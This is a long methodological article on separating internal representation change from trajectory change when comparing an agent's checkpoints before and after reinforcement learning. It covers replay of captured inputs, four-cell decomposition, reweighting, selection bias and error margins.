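# Comparing two model checkpoints on the same inputs while only one of them acts

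## Two models, one set of inputs

To measure what a stage of training changed inside a machine-learning model, researchers can run the same inputs through two checkpoints, which are saved sets of the model's weights. This is easy for a model that answers single questions, because both checkpoints can be given the same questions. It is harder for an agent, a model whose outputs software carries out in an environment such as a computer terminal, so that the result becomes part of the next input. Two checkpoints that act differently soon receive different inputs, and a measurement may then differ between them only because their inputs do. To avoid this, researchers can let one checkpoint act, store everything it receives, and run the other on the stored inputs without carrying out its outputs.

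### An agent before and after training

Suppose an agent repairs broken software through a terminal. Its developers save a checkpoint, train the model further with reinforcement learning (RL), and save a second checkpoint. In RL, the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. The developers also have an uncertainty probe, a small formula that computes a score from the numbers inside the model at a given step. They run each checkpoint on the same repair tasks, average the score over all steps, and find that the average is higher for the second checkpoint.

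The trained checkpoint's average score may be higher because training changed the representation. In that case, it would score higher than the earlier checkpoint even on the same half-finished repair, with the same error message at the bottom of the screen. The average could also rise without any such change if the trained checkpoint reaches different situations. For example, the earlier checkpoint might repeat one failing command until time runs out, so that most of its steps are nearly identical and easy, while the trained one moves on to unfamiliar configuration files and gets high scores there. The earlier checkpoint would have scored just as high on those files if it had reached them. The two averages can't separate these explanations, and both may hold at once, possibly with opposite effects on the score. If the representation changed, the developers may have to refit the probe, but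 if the agent merely reaches harder situations, the probe is working as intended.

The repeated command is realistic. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) trained language models to work in a terminal and counted how often the resulting agents repeated themselves. Their three main agents based on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B issued between 34.9 and 48.1 exact repeats of a command per run before RL, and 1.0 to 1.2 after. Before RL, the agents followed roughly half of their errors with the identical command; after RL, they did so under 1% of the time. A measurement averaged over the steps of such agents therefore covers very different transcripts before and after RL.

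The probe in the example is also realistic. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) reports that lightweight probes on a small language model's internal states predicted, with good accuracy, an uncertainty label based on how far the model's answers to a question differ in meaning. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses a grid world with a key and a door. Separate probes estimate the agent's position, whether it holds the key and what state the door is in. The researchers combine these estimates into one probability distribution over task states and compute its entropy, which is zero when all the probability is on one state and grows as the probability spreads over more states. However, a review, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), found no work testing whether a probe trained on question answering still works in an agent, so the developers in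 the example should train their probe on agent steps.

### Terms

A *policy* is a rule that maps what an agent has received so far to the agent's next action, or to a probability for each possible action. The *acting policy* is the model whose outputs the environment carries out. The *second checkpoint* gets the same inputs, but the environment does not carry out its outputs.

An *observation* is what reaches the model at one step, which is less than the state of the world. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) illustrates the difference with a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a living room, a camera turns the room into an image, and the network computes motor commands from the image. A replay reproduces the image but not the room. A *trajectory* is the sequence of observations and actions in one run. At each step, a language-model agent usually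 receives the task, its own earlier commands and the terminal output so far, along with the latest observation. The *captured input* at step *t*, written *x*ₜ, is all of this, stored exactly as the acting policy received it.

A *forward pass* is one computation from input to output, with no learning. Each layer of the network produces a vector of numbers called an *activation*. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) examines four families of language models whose activations hold between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers. A linear *probe* multiplies an activation *z* by a fixed list of weights *w* and adds an offset *b*, giving the score *w·z + b*. The researcher fits *w* and *b* beforehand on examples with known labels. Tsatsos notes that moving the activation at right angles to *w* does not change the score. Two checkpoints can therefore differ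 a good deal inside and still get the same probe score. A *readout* is any number taken from a forward pass, such as a probe score, the probability of a particular token (a word or piece of a word), or the entropy of the next-token distribution.

A model runs in *closed loop* when its actions change its next input, and in *open loop* when its inputs already exist, so its actions can't change them. In *teacher forcing*, an open-loop method, the researcher supplies a fixed text or log and records the model's prediction at every position instead of letting the model continue from its own output. *DreamTest* (2026) describes a learned simulator for testing RL agents that runs in both regimes. During training, the simulator receives the logged observation and action at each step and predicts what comes next. In use it has no log, so its own predictions become its inputs, and its errors can affect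 later steps, which teacher forcing prevented. In a paired comparison of checkpoints, the acting policy ran in closed loop and the second checkpoint runs in open loop.

### The procedure

1. Let one checkpoint act. In the running example this might be the trained agent, working through its repair tasks as usual.
2. Store its inputs, one *x*ₜ per step, complete and in order.
3. Run the second checkpoint on each *x*ₜ and discard whatever action it outputs. The next input is *x*ₜ₊₁ from the store, whatever the second checkpoint would have done.
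4. Take the same readout from both models. For a probe this means the same *w* and *b*, the same layer and the same position in the text. Position is easy to overlook: the grid-world researchers take activations both just before the model begins to reason and just before it acts, and a score from one moment isn't comparable with a score from the other.
5. Subtract step by step. With *r* for the readout, the difference at step *t* is *d*ₜ = *r*(after, *x*ₜ) − *r*(before, *x*ₜ). Average these differences only once the subtraction is done.

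If the differences are close to zero, the two checkpoints score the trained agent's situations alike, and the higher average on its own runs must come from the different situations it reached. If the differences are about as large as the original rise, the change in scoring can explain the rise by itself. Most real cases will fall in between, and separating the two effects takes some arithmetic and a second set of runs.

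The Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba applied the same steps to written reasoning in *Sparse but Critical* (2026). The RL-trained model writes a solution to a mathematics problem. The researchers then give that model and its predecessor the solution up to each token and compare their next-token distributions. The actions here are tokens, and nothing outside the text responds to them, so this is close to the simplest closed loop possible. In robotics, *Progress Probes P²* (2026) describes the middle part of the procedure for a single model. The researchers feed recorded observations to a robot's policy one at a time, collect the activations at every layer, and fit a linear probe to them.

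The procedure gives both checkpoints the same task, the same chance events in the environment and the same history up to each step. That history includes the acting policy's own outputs, so the second checkpoint reads commands that are presented as its own but were written by a different model, and it might never have issued some of them. The inputs are therefore less typical for the second checkpoint than for the first, and *d*ₜ includes any effect of this difference along with the effect of training that the researcher wants to measure. The procedure also does not show what would have happened after the second checkpoint deviated from the stored trajectory, because its actions are never carried out.

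### The same agents measured both ways

Zhang and colleagues' study is the closest to the running example, but it measures the model's output instead of using a probe. The measure is the entropy of the next-token distribution, averaged over the tokens in the agent's turns. The researchers prepared three versions of the 8-billion-parameter agent by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict recorded text. One version learned to predict only the commands in recorded terminal sessions, another learned to predict the commands and the terminal's responses together, and the third learned the responses first and then the commands. All three then went through the same RL procedure. The researchers measured each checkpoint's entropy once on 200 of its own runs and once on a shared set of 200 runs that the commands-only agent had produced before RL.

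| Fine-tuning before RL | Own runs: before → after RL | Shared runs: before → after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Commands only | 0.683 → 0.716 | 0.683 → 0.719 |
| Commands and responses together | 0.706 → 0.779 | 0.708 → 0.755 |
| Responses first, then commands | 0.704 → 0.684 | 0.711 → 0.717 |

The commands-only row uses the five-step procedure with the earlier checkpoint acting. Entropy rises by 0.033 on each checkpoint's own runs and by 0.036 on shared runs, so the rise doesn't depend on the trained agent reaching different situations. It is a little surprising that the change in transcripts barely affects the average, given that the same agent went from 45.7 repeated commands per run to 1.0.

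With joint training, the rise is about a third smaller on the shared runs (0.047 instead of 0.073). In the last row the sign flips. After RL, that agent looks more certain by 0.020 on its own runs but less certain by 0.006 on the shared runs. Zhang and colleagues give no error margins for these entropies, and 0.006 may well be noise. Still, someone with only the own-run figures would conclude that RL made the agent more certain, which the shared runs don't support.

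### A practice without a settled name

Researchers have arrived at this comparison separately and given it different names. Zhang and colleagues call their version "fixed-state entropy". *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (2026), a study of RL for continuous control, uses a "common-state audit", which scores every trained policy on the states that every other policy visited. Each policy applies its own input scaling to the shared raw states, so the scaled inputs can still differ. Changing which policy supplied the states moved any one policy's value on the main statistic by at most 6.37 percentage points, while two of the training variants differed by 35.23 points on the pooled states. The choice of inputs therefore couldn't have reversed the conclusion, unlike in the last row of the table above.

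Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of networks, use *model diffing* to mean any study of what changed inside a model between two checkpoints, on any inputs. The name comes from the line-by-line "diff" that programmers use to review a change in code. Software engineers use *shadow testing*, which AWS's *Shadow tests* describes as comparing a proposed change with the deployed system without affecting users. They mostly use it to check for configuration errors and measure performance, which doesn't require examining activations.

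The oldest related experiment comes from psychology, where in 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein coupled pairs of young animals so that both received the same visual input while only one steered. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built an RL counterpart called "tandem" learning, in which an active agent generates all the data and a passive one learns from it, as the passive animal was supposed to. The second checkpoint in a paired comparison has frozen weights and learns nothing, so the poor performance of passive learners in tandem experiments is not evidence against its readouts.

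### Two nearby designs

Measuring each model on its own runs produced the puzzle in the running example, but this design is still right for some purposes. A developer who wants to know how often a monitor will raise an alarm after release needs scores from the situations the released agent gets into, whatever the cause of those scores.

The other related method gives both models a fixed set of prompts that neither of them produced. Tsatsos uses XSTest, a set of 450 safe and unsafe requests, to train a probe on a base model and applies it unchanged to two successors that received the same prompts. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses 100 million pairs of activations from web pages and chat logs. A crosscoder is a dictionary of features learned jointly from the activations of two models on the same text. Fixed prompts are easy to share between laboratories, and neither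 model gains an advantage from reading its own writing. However, they cover a limited range of situations. If RL changed how the repair agent represents a half-edited configuration file forty commands into a job, a collection of single requests may contain nothing that would reveal it.

In an intermediate case, a third model produces the inputs. The lower two rows of the table are an example, since the shared runs there came from an agent with different fine-tuning. *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) is another example. It studies distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher. While the student writes, a frozen base model and its RL-trained successor both process the student's text, and the difference between their activations sets the direction of the student's training. The researchers recompute that difference for every new piece of student text because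 they want the change that RL made in the contexts the student actually reaches.

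## What the comparison estimates, and how precisely

The complete version of the comparison takes two sets of runs. Call the repair agent's earlier checkpoint A and its trained successor B. Each of them works through the tasks while the researchers store its inputs, and afterwards both models run on both stores. Write *Y*(*i*,*j*) for the mean readout of model *i* on the inputs captured from policy *j*. Two models and two policies give four averages, hence the name four-cell design. With invented scores for the uncertainty probe, they might be:

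| | Inputs captured from A | Inputs captured from B |
|---|---|---|
| Readout of A | *Y*(A,A) = 0.30 | *Y*(A,B) = 0.42 |
| Readout of B | *Y*(B,A) = 0.35 | *Y*(B,B) = 0.50 |

The developers started out with only 0.30 and 0.50, the score of each checkpoint on its own runs. Replay supplies the other two cells.

### Two ways to split the same difference

The rise to explain is *Y*(B,B) − *Y*(A,A) = 0.20. Adding and subtracting *Y*(B,A) splits it:

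*Y*(B,B) − *Y*(A,A) = [*Y*(B,A) − *Y*(A,A)] + [*Y*(B,B) − *Y*(B,A)]

0.20 = 0.05 + 0.15

The 0.05 is a difference between two models on the same inputs, so it is the internal part. The 0.15 is a difference between two sets of inputs for the same model, so it is the trajectory part. But the researchers could just as well have added and subtracted *Y*(A,B):

*Y*(B,B) − *Y*(A,A) = [*Y*(B,B) − *Y*(A,B)] + [*Y*(A,B) − *Y*(A,A)]

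0.20 = 0.08 + 0.12

Now the internal part is 0.08 and the trajectory part 0.12. Both splits are exact. They differ by the interaction:

*Y*(B,B) − *Y*(B,A) − *Y*(A,B) + *Y*(A,A) = 0.03

To see where the interaction comes from, suppose every step involves either a repeated command or an unfamiliar configuration file. A spends 80% of its steps on repeated commands and 20% on unfamiliar files, while B spends half on each. On repeated commands, A's mean score is 0.22 and B's is 0.25. On unfamiliar files, A's is 0.62 and B's is 0.75. These figures reproduce all four cells. For example, *Y*(B,A) is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.35.

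Training therefore raised the score by 0.03 on repeated commands and by 0.13 on unfamiliar files. Averaged over A's mixture of steps, that makes 0.05, and over B's mixture 0.08. The interaction is the extra time B spends on unfamiliar files (0.3 of its steps) multiplied by the extra effect training had there (0.10). In general, if *p*ⱼ(*x*) is the share of policy *j*'s steps that have input *x*, and *r*ᵢ(*x*) is model *i*'s readout on it, the interaction is

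Σₓ [*p*_B(*x*) − *p*_A(*x*)] · [*r*_B(*x*) − *r*_A(*x*)].

It is zero if training changed the readout equally everywhere, or if the two policies visit the same inputs equally often. It is positive if the trained agent spends more of its time where training raised the readout most.

Replaying in only one direction gives a correct result, but only for the situations one policy encounters. If A had never opened an unfamiliar file, the internal part on A's inputs would have been 0.03, even if training had doubled the score on such files. The results for Zhang and colleagues' commands-only agent have this limitation because only three of the four cells are known. Those cells give an internal part of 0.036, measured only on transcripts full of repeated commands, and a trajectory part of −0.003 (0.716 − 0.719). The missing cell is the earlier checkpoint on the trained agent's transcripts, which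 contain hardly any repeats.

Which direction is more useful depends on the purpose. A developer checking whether an old probe still works on the agent now in service should look at the internal part on B's inputs, because the probe will be used on inputs like those. The internal part on A's inputs is more useful for checking whether conclusions drawn from a large archive of old logs with A's activations would still hold with B's. If there is no reason to prefer either, the results should include both, along with the interaction.

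### The same arithmetic for death rates and wages

Demographers face this problem when they compare death rates between countries. One country's rate may be higher because its death rate is higher at every age, or because its people are older. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, trace the standard method to the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa, who published it in 1955. The death rate at a given age corresponds to the readout on a given input, and the age distribution to the distribution of inputs. Kitagawa gave a three-part version, with the interaction as a separate term, and a two-part version that weights each difference by the average of the two groups. In the worked example, the three parts could be 0.05, 0.12 and 0.03, and the two parts 0.065 and 0.135.

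In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a regression version for wage gaps, such as the one between men and women. It splits the gap into a part due to differences in characteristics such as education and experience, and a part due to differences in what the labour market pays for them. The method now often goes by all three names. Oaxaca and Sierminska have reservations about this because they find the two methods identical only when the outcome is binary, all explanatory variables are categories and the regressions are ordinary linear ones.

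Comparing checkpoints has two advantages over studying wages. First, a researcher can run B on A's inputs and observe the result, whereas economists have to use a regression to estimate what a particular woman would have earned under the men's pay structure. Second, a wage regression always leaves out something that affects pay, but if the capture is complete, the captured input and the weights together determine the readout, apart from small numerical variations.

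The results still depend on the reference group, however, and changing it can reverse a part's sign, which is worse than a difference between 0.05 and 0.08. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, compared the hospital mortality of men and women in intensive care, using 139 subsets of one dataset. With linear regression, changing the reference group reversed the sign of at least one of the two parts in 27 subsets, though only two of those reversals were significant at the 5% level. With a pretrained transformer, there were 76 reversals, 19 of them significant. Among patients with a moderately raised heart rate, men's mortality was 3.5 percentage points higher than women's. With women as the reference group, the patients' condition on admission accounted for 2.1 points of this difference. With men as the reference group, it accounted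 for −0.7 points, which was not distinguishable from zero.

More data would not remove such reversals, as Quintero and colleagues prove for the linear case. For example, suppose training the repair agent lowers the score by 0.04 on repeated commands and raises it by 0.10 on unfamiliar files. The internal part is then −0.012 on A's inputs and +0.03 on B's. Averaging these to 0.009 would make it look as if training did almost nothing, even though it lowered the score on repeated commands and raised it on unfamiliar files. Quintero and colleagues therefore recommend always reporting both directions and are wary of averaging them.

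### The performance difference lemma

Reinforcement learning has its own result about two policies and the states they visit, the performance difference lemma, which Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002. Let *J*(A) be the total reward that policy A can expect over a run. The *advantage* Adv_A(*x*,*a*) is the gain in expected total reward from taking action *a* at input *x* and following A from then on, instead of following A straight away. The lemma for runs with a fixed number of steps is

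*J*(B) − *J*(A) = E_B [ Σₜ Adv_A(*x*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ],

where E_B means that the inputs and actions come from runs in which B acts. So one can compute the whole difference between the two policies on B's inputs alone, with no separate trajectory part. This is possible because the advantage of an action already includes what happens afterwards. A probe score at one step includes nothing of the kind, which is why the four-cell design needs two terms.

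The lemma does apply to the trajectory part itself. Keep one model's readout fixed and treat it as if it were the reward. For runs of *T* steps the expected total is *T* times *Y*(*i*,*j*), so

*Y*(*i*,B) − *Y*(*i*,A) = (1/*T*) · E_B [ Σₜ Adv_A(*x*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ],

with the advantages now counted in units of the readout. In the example, some of the 0.15 would come from the step at which B stops repeating a command and opens a configuration file, because that action leads to many later steps with high scores. A researcher could use this to find the decisions that sent the agent into different situations. To estimate the advantages, though, A would have to take over in the live environment from a point that B had reached. Stored inputs don't allow that.

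### How much the two policies' inputs overlap

Sometimes there is only one set of runs. B may be too expensive to run again, or its developers may not want it to act yet, and they would like A's runs to stand in for the missing ones. In principle this works by reweighting. The probability of a run is a product of the probabilities with which the environment responded and the probabilities with which the policy chose its actions. The environment's factors are the same for both policies and cancel in the ratio, which leaves

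*W* = Πₜ π_B(*a*ₜ | *x*ₜ) / π_A(*a*ₜ | *x*ₜ),

where π_B(*a*ₜ | *x*ₜ) is the probability that B takes the recorded action on the recorded input. Replay provides all of these numbers. If A has at least some chance of doing whatever B might do, then averaging over A's runs with weights *W* gives the average over B's runs.

This works poorly for long runs. If B is 0.9 times as likely as A to take each recorded action, the run's weight is 0.35 after 10 steps, 0.12 after 20 and about 0.015 after 40. A ratio of 0.9 is not a large disagreement for a language model, since a 20-token command reaches it if each token is half a percent less likely under B. Across all the runs that A could produce, the weights average 1. If a typical run has a weight of 0.015, a few rare runs must have very large weights, and the estimate depends mostly on whether the sample includes one of them. As a rough guide, if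 the logarithm of the weight is normally distributed around the logarithm of 0.015, it takes about 4,600 runs from A to match the precision of a single run from B.

With all four cells, reweighting is unnecessary. Overlap still matters for interpretation because the 0.05 on A's inputs includes B's response to atypical transcripts, and little of that response may carry over to B's ordinary work.

One remedy is to compare the models only on inputs that are common under both policies. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) developed such a method for a related problem in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. A model that predicts employment was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and 61% accurate in Maryland. The populations differ, and the relation between demographics and employment may differ too. They compare that relation only on a shared distribution,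 which gives more weight to people who are common in both states. If *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) are the frequencies of a person of type *x* in the two states, the shared distribution is proportional to *p*(*x*)*q*(*x*) / (*p*(*x*) + *q*(*x*)). They estimate it by training a classifier to predict which state a person comes from.

For two checkpoints, the classifier would predict which policy produced an input. If there are equally many inputs from each, the researcher weights each input by the estimated probability that it came from the other policy. Inputs that the classifier confidently assigns to the correct policy then get little weight. In the example with two kinds of step, the shared distribution has 68% repeated commands and 32% unfamiliar files, and the internal part measured on this distribution accounts for 0.062 of the 0.20. Of the rest, 0.047 comes from moving from A's mixture to the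 shared one, measured with A's readout, and 0.091 comes from moving from the shared mixture to B's, measured with B's readout.

In the employment study, people who are absent from one state can't be compared because they have no outcomes there. Two checkpoints, however, both return a number for any input, however odd, so someone has to check the overlap deliberately. Whole transcripts may overlap very little, since a classifier could separate Zhang and colleagues' agents before and after RL just by counting repeated commands. Cai and colleagues' method also works with coarser descriptions, such as the type of command and the kind of error message. More situations then count as shared, and the comparison is still paired because both models receive the identical input.

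### Choosing steps by the acting model's readout

If the developers run B only on the steps where A's uncertainty score was highest, B's scores will probably be lower than A's even if training did not make the agent more certain in difficult moments. Lower scores on those steps would therefore not show that training had this effect.

Let *a* and *b* be the two models' readouts on the same input, both measured from their common mean, and suppose that

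*a* = *s* + *u* and *b* = *s* + *v*.

Here *s* is the signal, which depends on the input and is the same for both models. The noise terms *u* and *v* are peculiar to each model. They have mean zero and equal variance, and are independent of each other and of the signal. The models are equivalent in the sense that neither scores systematically higher. If all the terms follow normal distributions, the expected readout of B at steps where A's readout is *a* is

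E[*b* | *a*] = *a* · Var(*s*) / (Var(*s*) + Var(*u*)).

With equal signal and noise variance the fraction is one half, so when A's readout is 2, B's expected readout is 1. A high *a* tends to come from both a high *s* and a high *u*, and B shares only the *s*. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If both variances are 1 and the developers take the top tenth of A's steps, A's readout averages about 2.5 on those steps and B's averages about 1.2.

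Even though a forward pass involves no randomness, the noise *u* can be a fixed quirk of A's weights that makes the probe overshoot on certain inputs. A checkpoint from another training run would have different quirks. An identity test, which puts the same checkpoint on both sides, fails to detect this error because *u* and *v* are then the same number, so the two readouts agree exactly and selection does no harm. A more informative test uses two checkpoints that differ only in the random seed of their training.

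The same mistake has less obvious forms. If a monitor stores inputs only when A's score triggers an alarm, the stored inputs are already a selected sample. A plot of the difference *b* − *a* against *a* slopes downwards for equivalent models, which makes it look as if training had moderated extreme scores. A researcher can avoid the mistake by selecting on something other than A's readout, such as the step number, the task, an error message in the terminal or the readout of a third checkpoint. Selecting on the average of *a* and *b* also works if the two have the same variance, because it favours neither model. A quick check is to repeat the selection using B's scores. If the steps with the highest scores under B have lower scores under A, and vice versa, at least part of the drop is regression to the mean.

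Choosing a measure because it showed a large difference can also inflate the estimate. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned small language models on medical advice and compared one trained on subtly harmful answers with one trained on correct answers. A preliminary run covered seven kinds of undesirable behaviour, and Kaplan kept the two that had shifted most clearly. For one of them, self-interest, the share of acceptable answers fell by about 18 percentage points in the preliminary run and by 12 points on new questions Kaplan wrote for the main study. The preliminary interval ran from about 7 to 30 points, so the two results are compatible, but one should expect some shrinkage. A team that tries twenty probes on a pair of checkpoints and reports the one with the largest difference should measure that difference again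 on new runs.

### Why pairing helps

Even with well-chosen steps, the four averages would come out somewhat differently if the agents worked through another set of tasks. The usual reference on this point for language models is Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which treats the questions of a benchmark as a sample from a much larger population of possible questions. Captured inputs can take the place of the questions. If *n* inputs are independent, the variance of the mean paired difference is

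[Var(*a*) + Var(*b*) − 2 Cov(*a*,*b*)] / *n*.

Without pairing, the covariance term drops out. When both readouts have variance σ² and correlation ρ, pairing reduces the variance from 2σ²/*n* to 2σ²(1 − ρ)/*n*. A correlation of 0.5 halves the variance, and a correlation of 0.9 cuts it to a tenth. (In a worked example with a correlation of 0.5, Miller gives a reduction of only one third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but the paper's own formula gives 1/12, a reduction of half.) Pairing doesn't change the variance if the readouts are uncorrelated, and increases it if they are negatively correlated.

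A checkpoint and its direct successor usually agree on which inputs get high scores, so the gain from pairing should often be large. This usually makes the internal part, *Y*(B,A) − *Y*(A,A), easier to measure than the trajectory part, *Y*(B,B) − *Y*(B,A). The first is an average of paired differences, while the second compares different runs. If both agents attempt the same tasks, their runs can still be paired by task, because a difficult task may raise the score in both. But the runs diverge, so their scores will normally be less correlated.

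Replay nearly eliminates prediction noise, which comes from the randomness of a model's answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and measures both on a mathematics benchmark using 1,000 answers per question. A probe score or a token probability is computed from the forward pass, so it contains no randomness from sampled answers. Miller recommends next-token probabilities for the same reason where they suit the evaluation. However, the acting policy did sample its actions, and another attempt at the same task would have produced other inputs, so the agent's randomness still affects which inputs are captured for replay.

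### Steps within a run are not independent

Fifty runs of 40 steps make 2,000 paired differences, and it would be a serious mistake to put *n* = 2,000 into the formula. Consecutive steps share a task, a history and often the same error message. The *intraclass correlation* measures this similarity. It is the correlation between two steps from the same run, with 0 for steps that are no more alike than steps from different runs and 1 for steps that are all identical within a run. For *m* steps per run and an intraclass correlation of *c*, the variance of the overall mean is larger than for independent steps by the factor

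1 + (*m* − 1)*c*.

With *m* = 40 and *c* = 0.3, the factor is 12.7, so the 2,000 steps are equivalent to about 157 independent ones. A standard error calculated as if the steps were independent is too small by a factor of 3.6. Doubling the length of the 50 runs to 80 steps would raise the equivalent number only to 162, and infinitely long runs would raise it only to 167. Doubling the number of runs to 100 would raise it to 315. A team with a fixed number of forward passes should therefore capture many runs and, if necessary, score only some of the steps in each.

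For the internal part, the relevant intraclass correlation is that of the differences between the two models, which can be quite unlike that of their scores. Both models may score high throughout a difficult run while the difference between them varies from step to step as if the steps were unrelated. Researchers should estimate the correlation of the differences from their own data.

Miller gives a formula that needs no equal run lengths and no separate estimate of *c*. It is known as the clustered standard error. For paired differences *d* with overall mean *d̄*, it is

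SE = (1/*n*) · √( Σ_runs Σ_*s* Σ_*t* (*d*ₛ − *d̄*)(*d*ₜ − *d̄*) ),

where *s* and *t* go over all pairs of steps in the same run, including each step with itself. If the deviations within a run tend to have the same sign, their products are positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error three times the naive one for an Anthropic model. On a mathematics test that poses the same questions in several languages, the ratio was 1.9.

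Calculating error margins for the worked example requires a few more assumptions. Suppose the readouts have a standard deviation of 0.2 in every cell and a correlation of 0.9 between models. Each policy supplies 50 runs of 40 steps, with every run on a different task. The intraclass correlation is 0.3 for both the readouts and the differences.

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
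| Internal part on A's inputs | 0.05 | 0.036 to 0.064 |
| Internal part on B's inputs | 0.08 | 0.066 to 0.094 |
| Trajectory part with B's readout | 0.15 | 0.106 to 0.194 |
| Trajectory part with A's readout | 0.12 | 0.076 to 0.164 |
| Interaction | 0.03 | 0.010 to 0.050 |

With the same number of runs, the interval for the trajectory part is about three times as wide as the one for the internal part. The interaction estimate is more precise than one might expect from a combination of four averages, because it is the difference between two paired differences. In a real study with a correlation of 0.5, the interaction would be hard to distinguish from zero.

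### Resampling runs or tasks

These formulas suit simple averages. For ratios, medians or the reweighted comparison on a shared distribution, resampling is easier. The researcher draws 50 runs at random from the original 50, with replacement, and keeps all the steps and both models' readouts from each drawn run. Drawing single steps instead would treat them as independent. The researcher then recomputes the internal part, repeats the procedure perhaps 10,000 times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

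If the agents attempt each task several times, the runs on one task resemble each other too, so the resampling should draw whole tasks. Each drawn task should include both policies' runs, so that all four cells come from the same tasks in every repetition. Kaplan does something similar with questions, drawing each one together with all six of its paraphrases.

The researchers first have to decide whether to weight every step or every run equally. An agent that repeats a failing command until time runs out produces a long run, and an average over steps gives long runs the most weight. Averaging within each run first, then across runs, gives every run the same weight. The two averages can differ considerably, and so can the resulting internal parts. Either average is acceptable, but all four cells have to use the same one.

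Fifty runs is also a small sample. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that intervals based on the central limit theorem, such as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, are adequate for benchmarks with thousands of examples but not for small, specialised ones. The paper's full title puts the limit at a few hundred data points. For agents, the relevant count is closer to the number of runs or tasks than to the number of steps, and few agent studies have several hundred tasks. Resampling does not fully solve this, because 50 runs contain limited information about rare runs, so the intervals in the table are probably a little too narrow.

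### When the difference is close to zero

A team often hopes to find that nothing changed, for example so it can keep its old probe. A non-significant difference doesn't show this, since a small or noisy study rarely finds anything significant. If the internal part were 0.010 with a standard error of 0.007, for instance, the 95% interval would include zero. To claim equivalence, the team needs a margin within which a change would not matter in practice, preferably chosen before it sees the data. It then checks whether the whole 90% interval, here −0.002 to 0.022, lies within that margin. (The interval is 90% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests at 5% each.) In this example, the team could call the checkpoints equivalent with a margin of 0.03 but not with one of 0.02.

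Researchers can calculate in advance the smallest difference that a study will detect 80% of the time. With a two-sided test at the 5% level, it is 2.8 standard errors, or 0.020 in this case. Kaplan reports this figure for each comparison. With 30 questions in six paraphrases each, the study could detect a shift of 3.2 percentage points in self-interest for one pair of models. On 35 single questions about harmful requests, the figure for the same pair was 14.7 points, so finding no shift there would be very weak evidence that none exists.

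Kaplan also tested the procedure on cases where the true difference is zero. Each of 40 model configurations answered all the self-interest questions twice, and the analysis compared the two sets of answers as though they came from different models. The 95% intervals excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. Replay allows a similar test, which splits A's runs at random into two halves, treats them as coming from two policies, and checks that the trajectory part is close to zero. This also tests the error margins, which an identity test on the same inputs cannot do because it should return exactly zero if everything works.

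A finding of equivalence applies only to the inputs and settings tested. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, one of Kaplan's models, fine-tuned on data that was 75% harmful, gave acceptable answers to the self-interest questions 1.2 points less often than the model trained on correct advice (interval −3.2 to +1.4). With reasoning off, the same weights gave a difference of 30 points.

For agents, the missing condition is often a particular history. In *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation*, Galozy (2026) has agents move through a grid world with two possible goal locations, where a detour reveals the correct one. An agent that skips the detour and always heads for the more common goal gets a high return when that goal is correct 90% of the time, but does badly when the frequencies are reversed. To tell such policies apart, Galozy presents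 the same final observation after different histories and compares the action probabilities. Two policies count as equivalent if the largest difference over a chosen set of histories stays below a limit. Inputs captured from an agent that always met the common case could not be used to tell these policies apart.

Opposite changes can cancel in the mean, which is another reason to use the largest difference instead. If the readout rises by 0.1 on half of the inputs and falls by 0.1 on the other half, the mean difference is zero, and its interval is narrow if there are enough runs. Anyone claiming that nothing changed should therefore also report the mean absolute difference, or the differences by kind of step.

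### One pair of checkpoints is one training run

All the intervals so far describe two particular sets of weights. They do not include the variation that would come from training again with another random seed. Many claims people want to make, such as "RL makes agents less certain", are about a training method. For those claims, one pair of checkpoints is a sample of one, no matter how many runs it has produced.

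Seeds can matter even when behaviour is identical. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained 100 small networks on the same demonstrations of a simulated taxi task, varying only the seed. For the goal of completing five jobs, they computed every state that each network could reach and the probability of every transition. These were identical for 82 of the networks, so between any two of them the trajectory part is zero for any readout, and the overlap is complete. Yet the networks differed in how strongly their outputs depended on each input feature. The differences were modest, and in the published selection all the networks ranked the same feature first. But they mattered when the researchers gave five of these networks longer tasks. The probability of completing seven jobs was 0 for two of them and 0.18, 0.94 and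 1 for the other three.

A before-and-after comparison of any two of those networks would have shown an internal difference, and readers might have attributed it to whatever the developers had changed in between. The case is somewhat extreme, because those networks started from different random weights, while B starts from A's weights and only the later stage of training varies. Kaplan repeated some of the fine-tuning runs from the same starting model with a second seed and found close agreement in the answers, with drops of 12.1 and 12.4 points after fully harmful training, and of 1.2 and 2.3 points after training that was 75% harmful. This is encouraging, but the check is still needed because answers on a fixed set of questions may well be more stable than probe scores.

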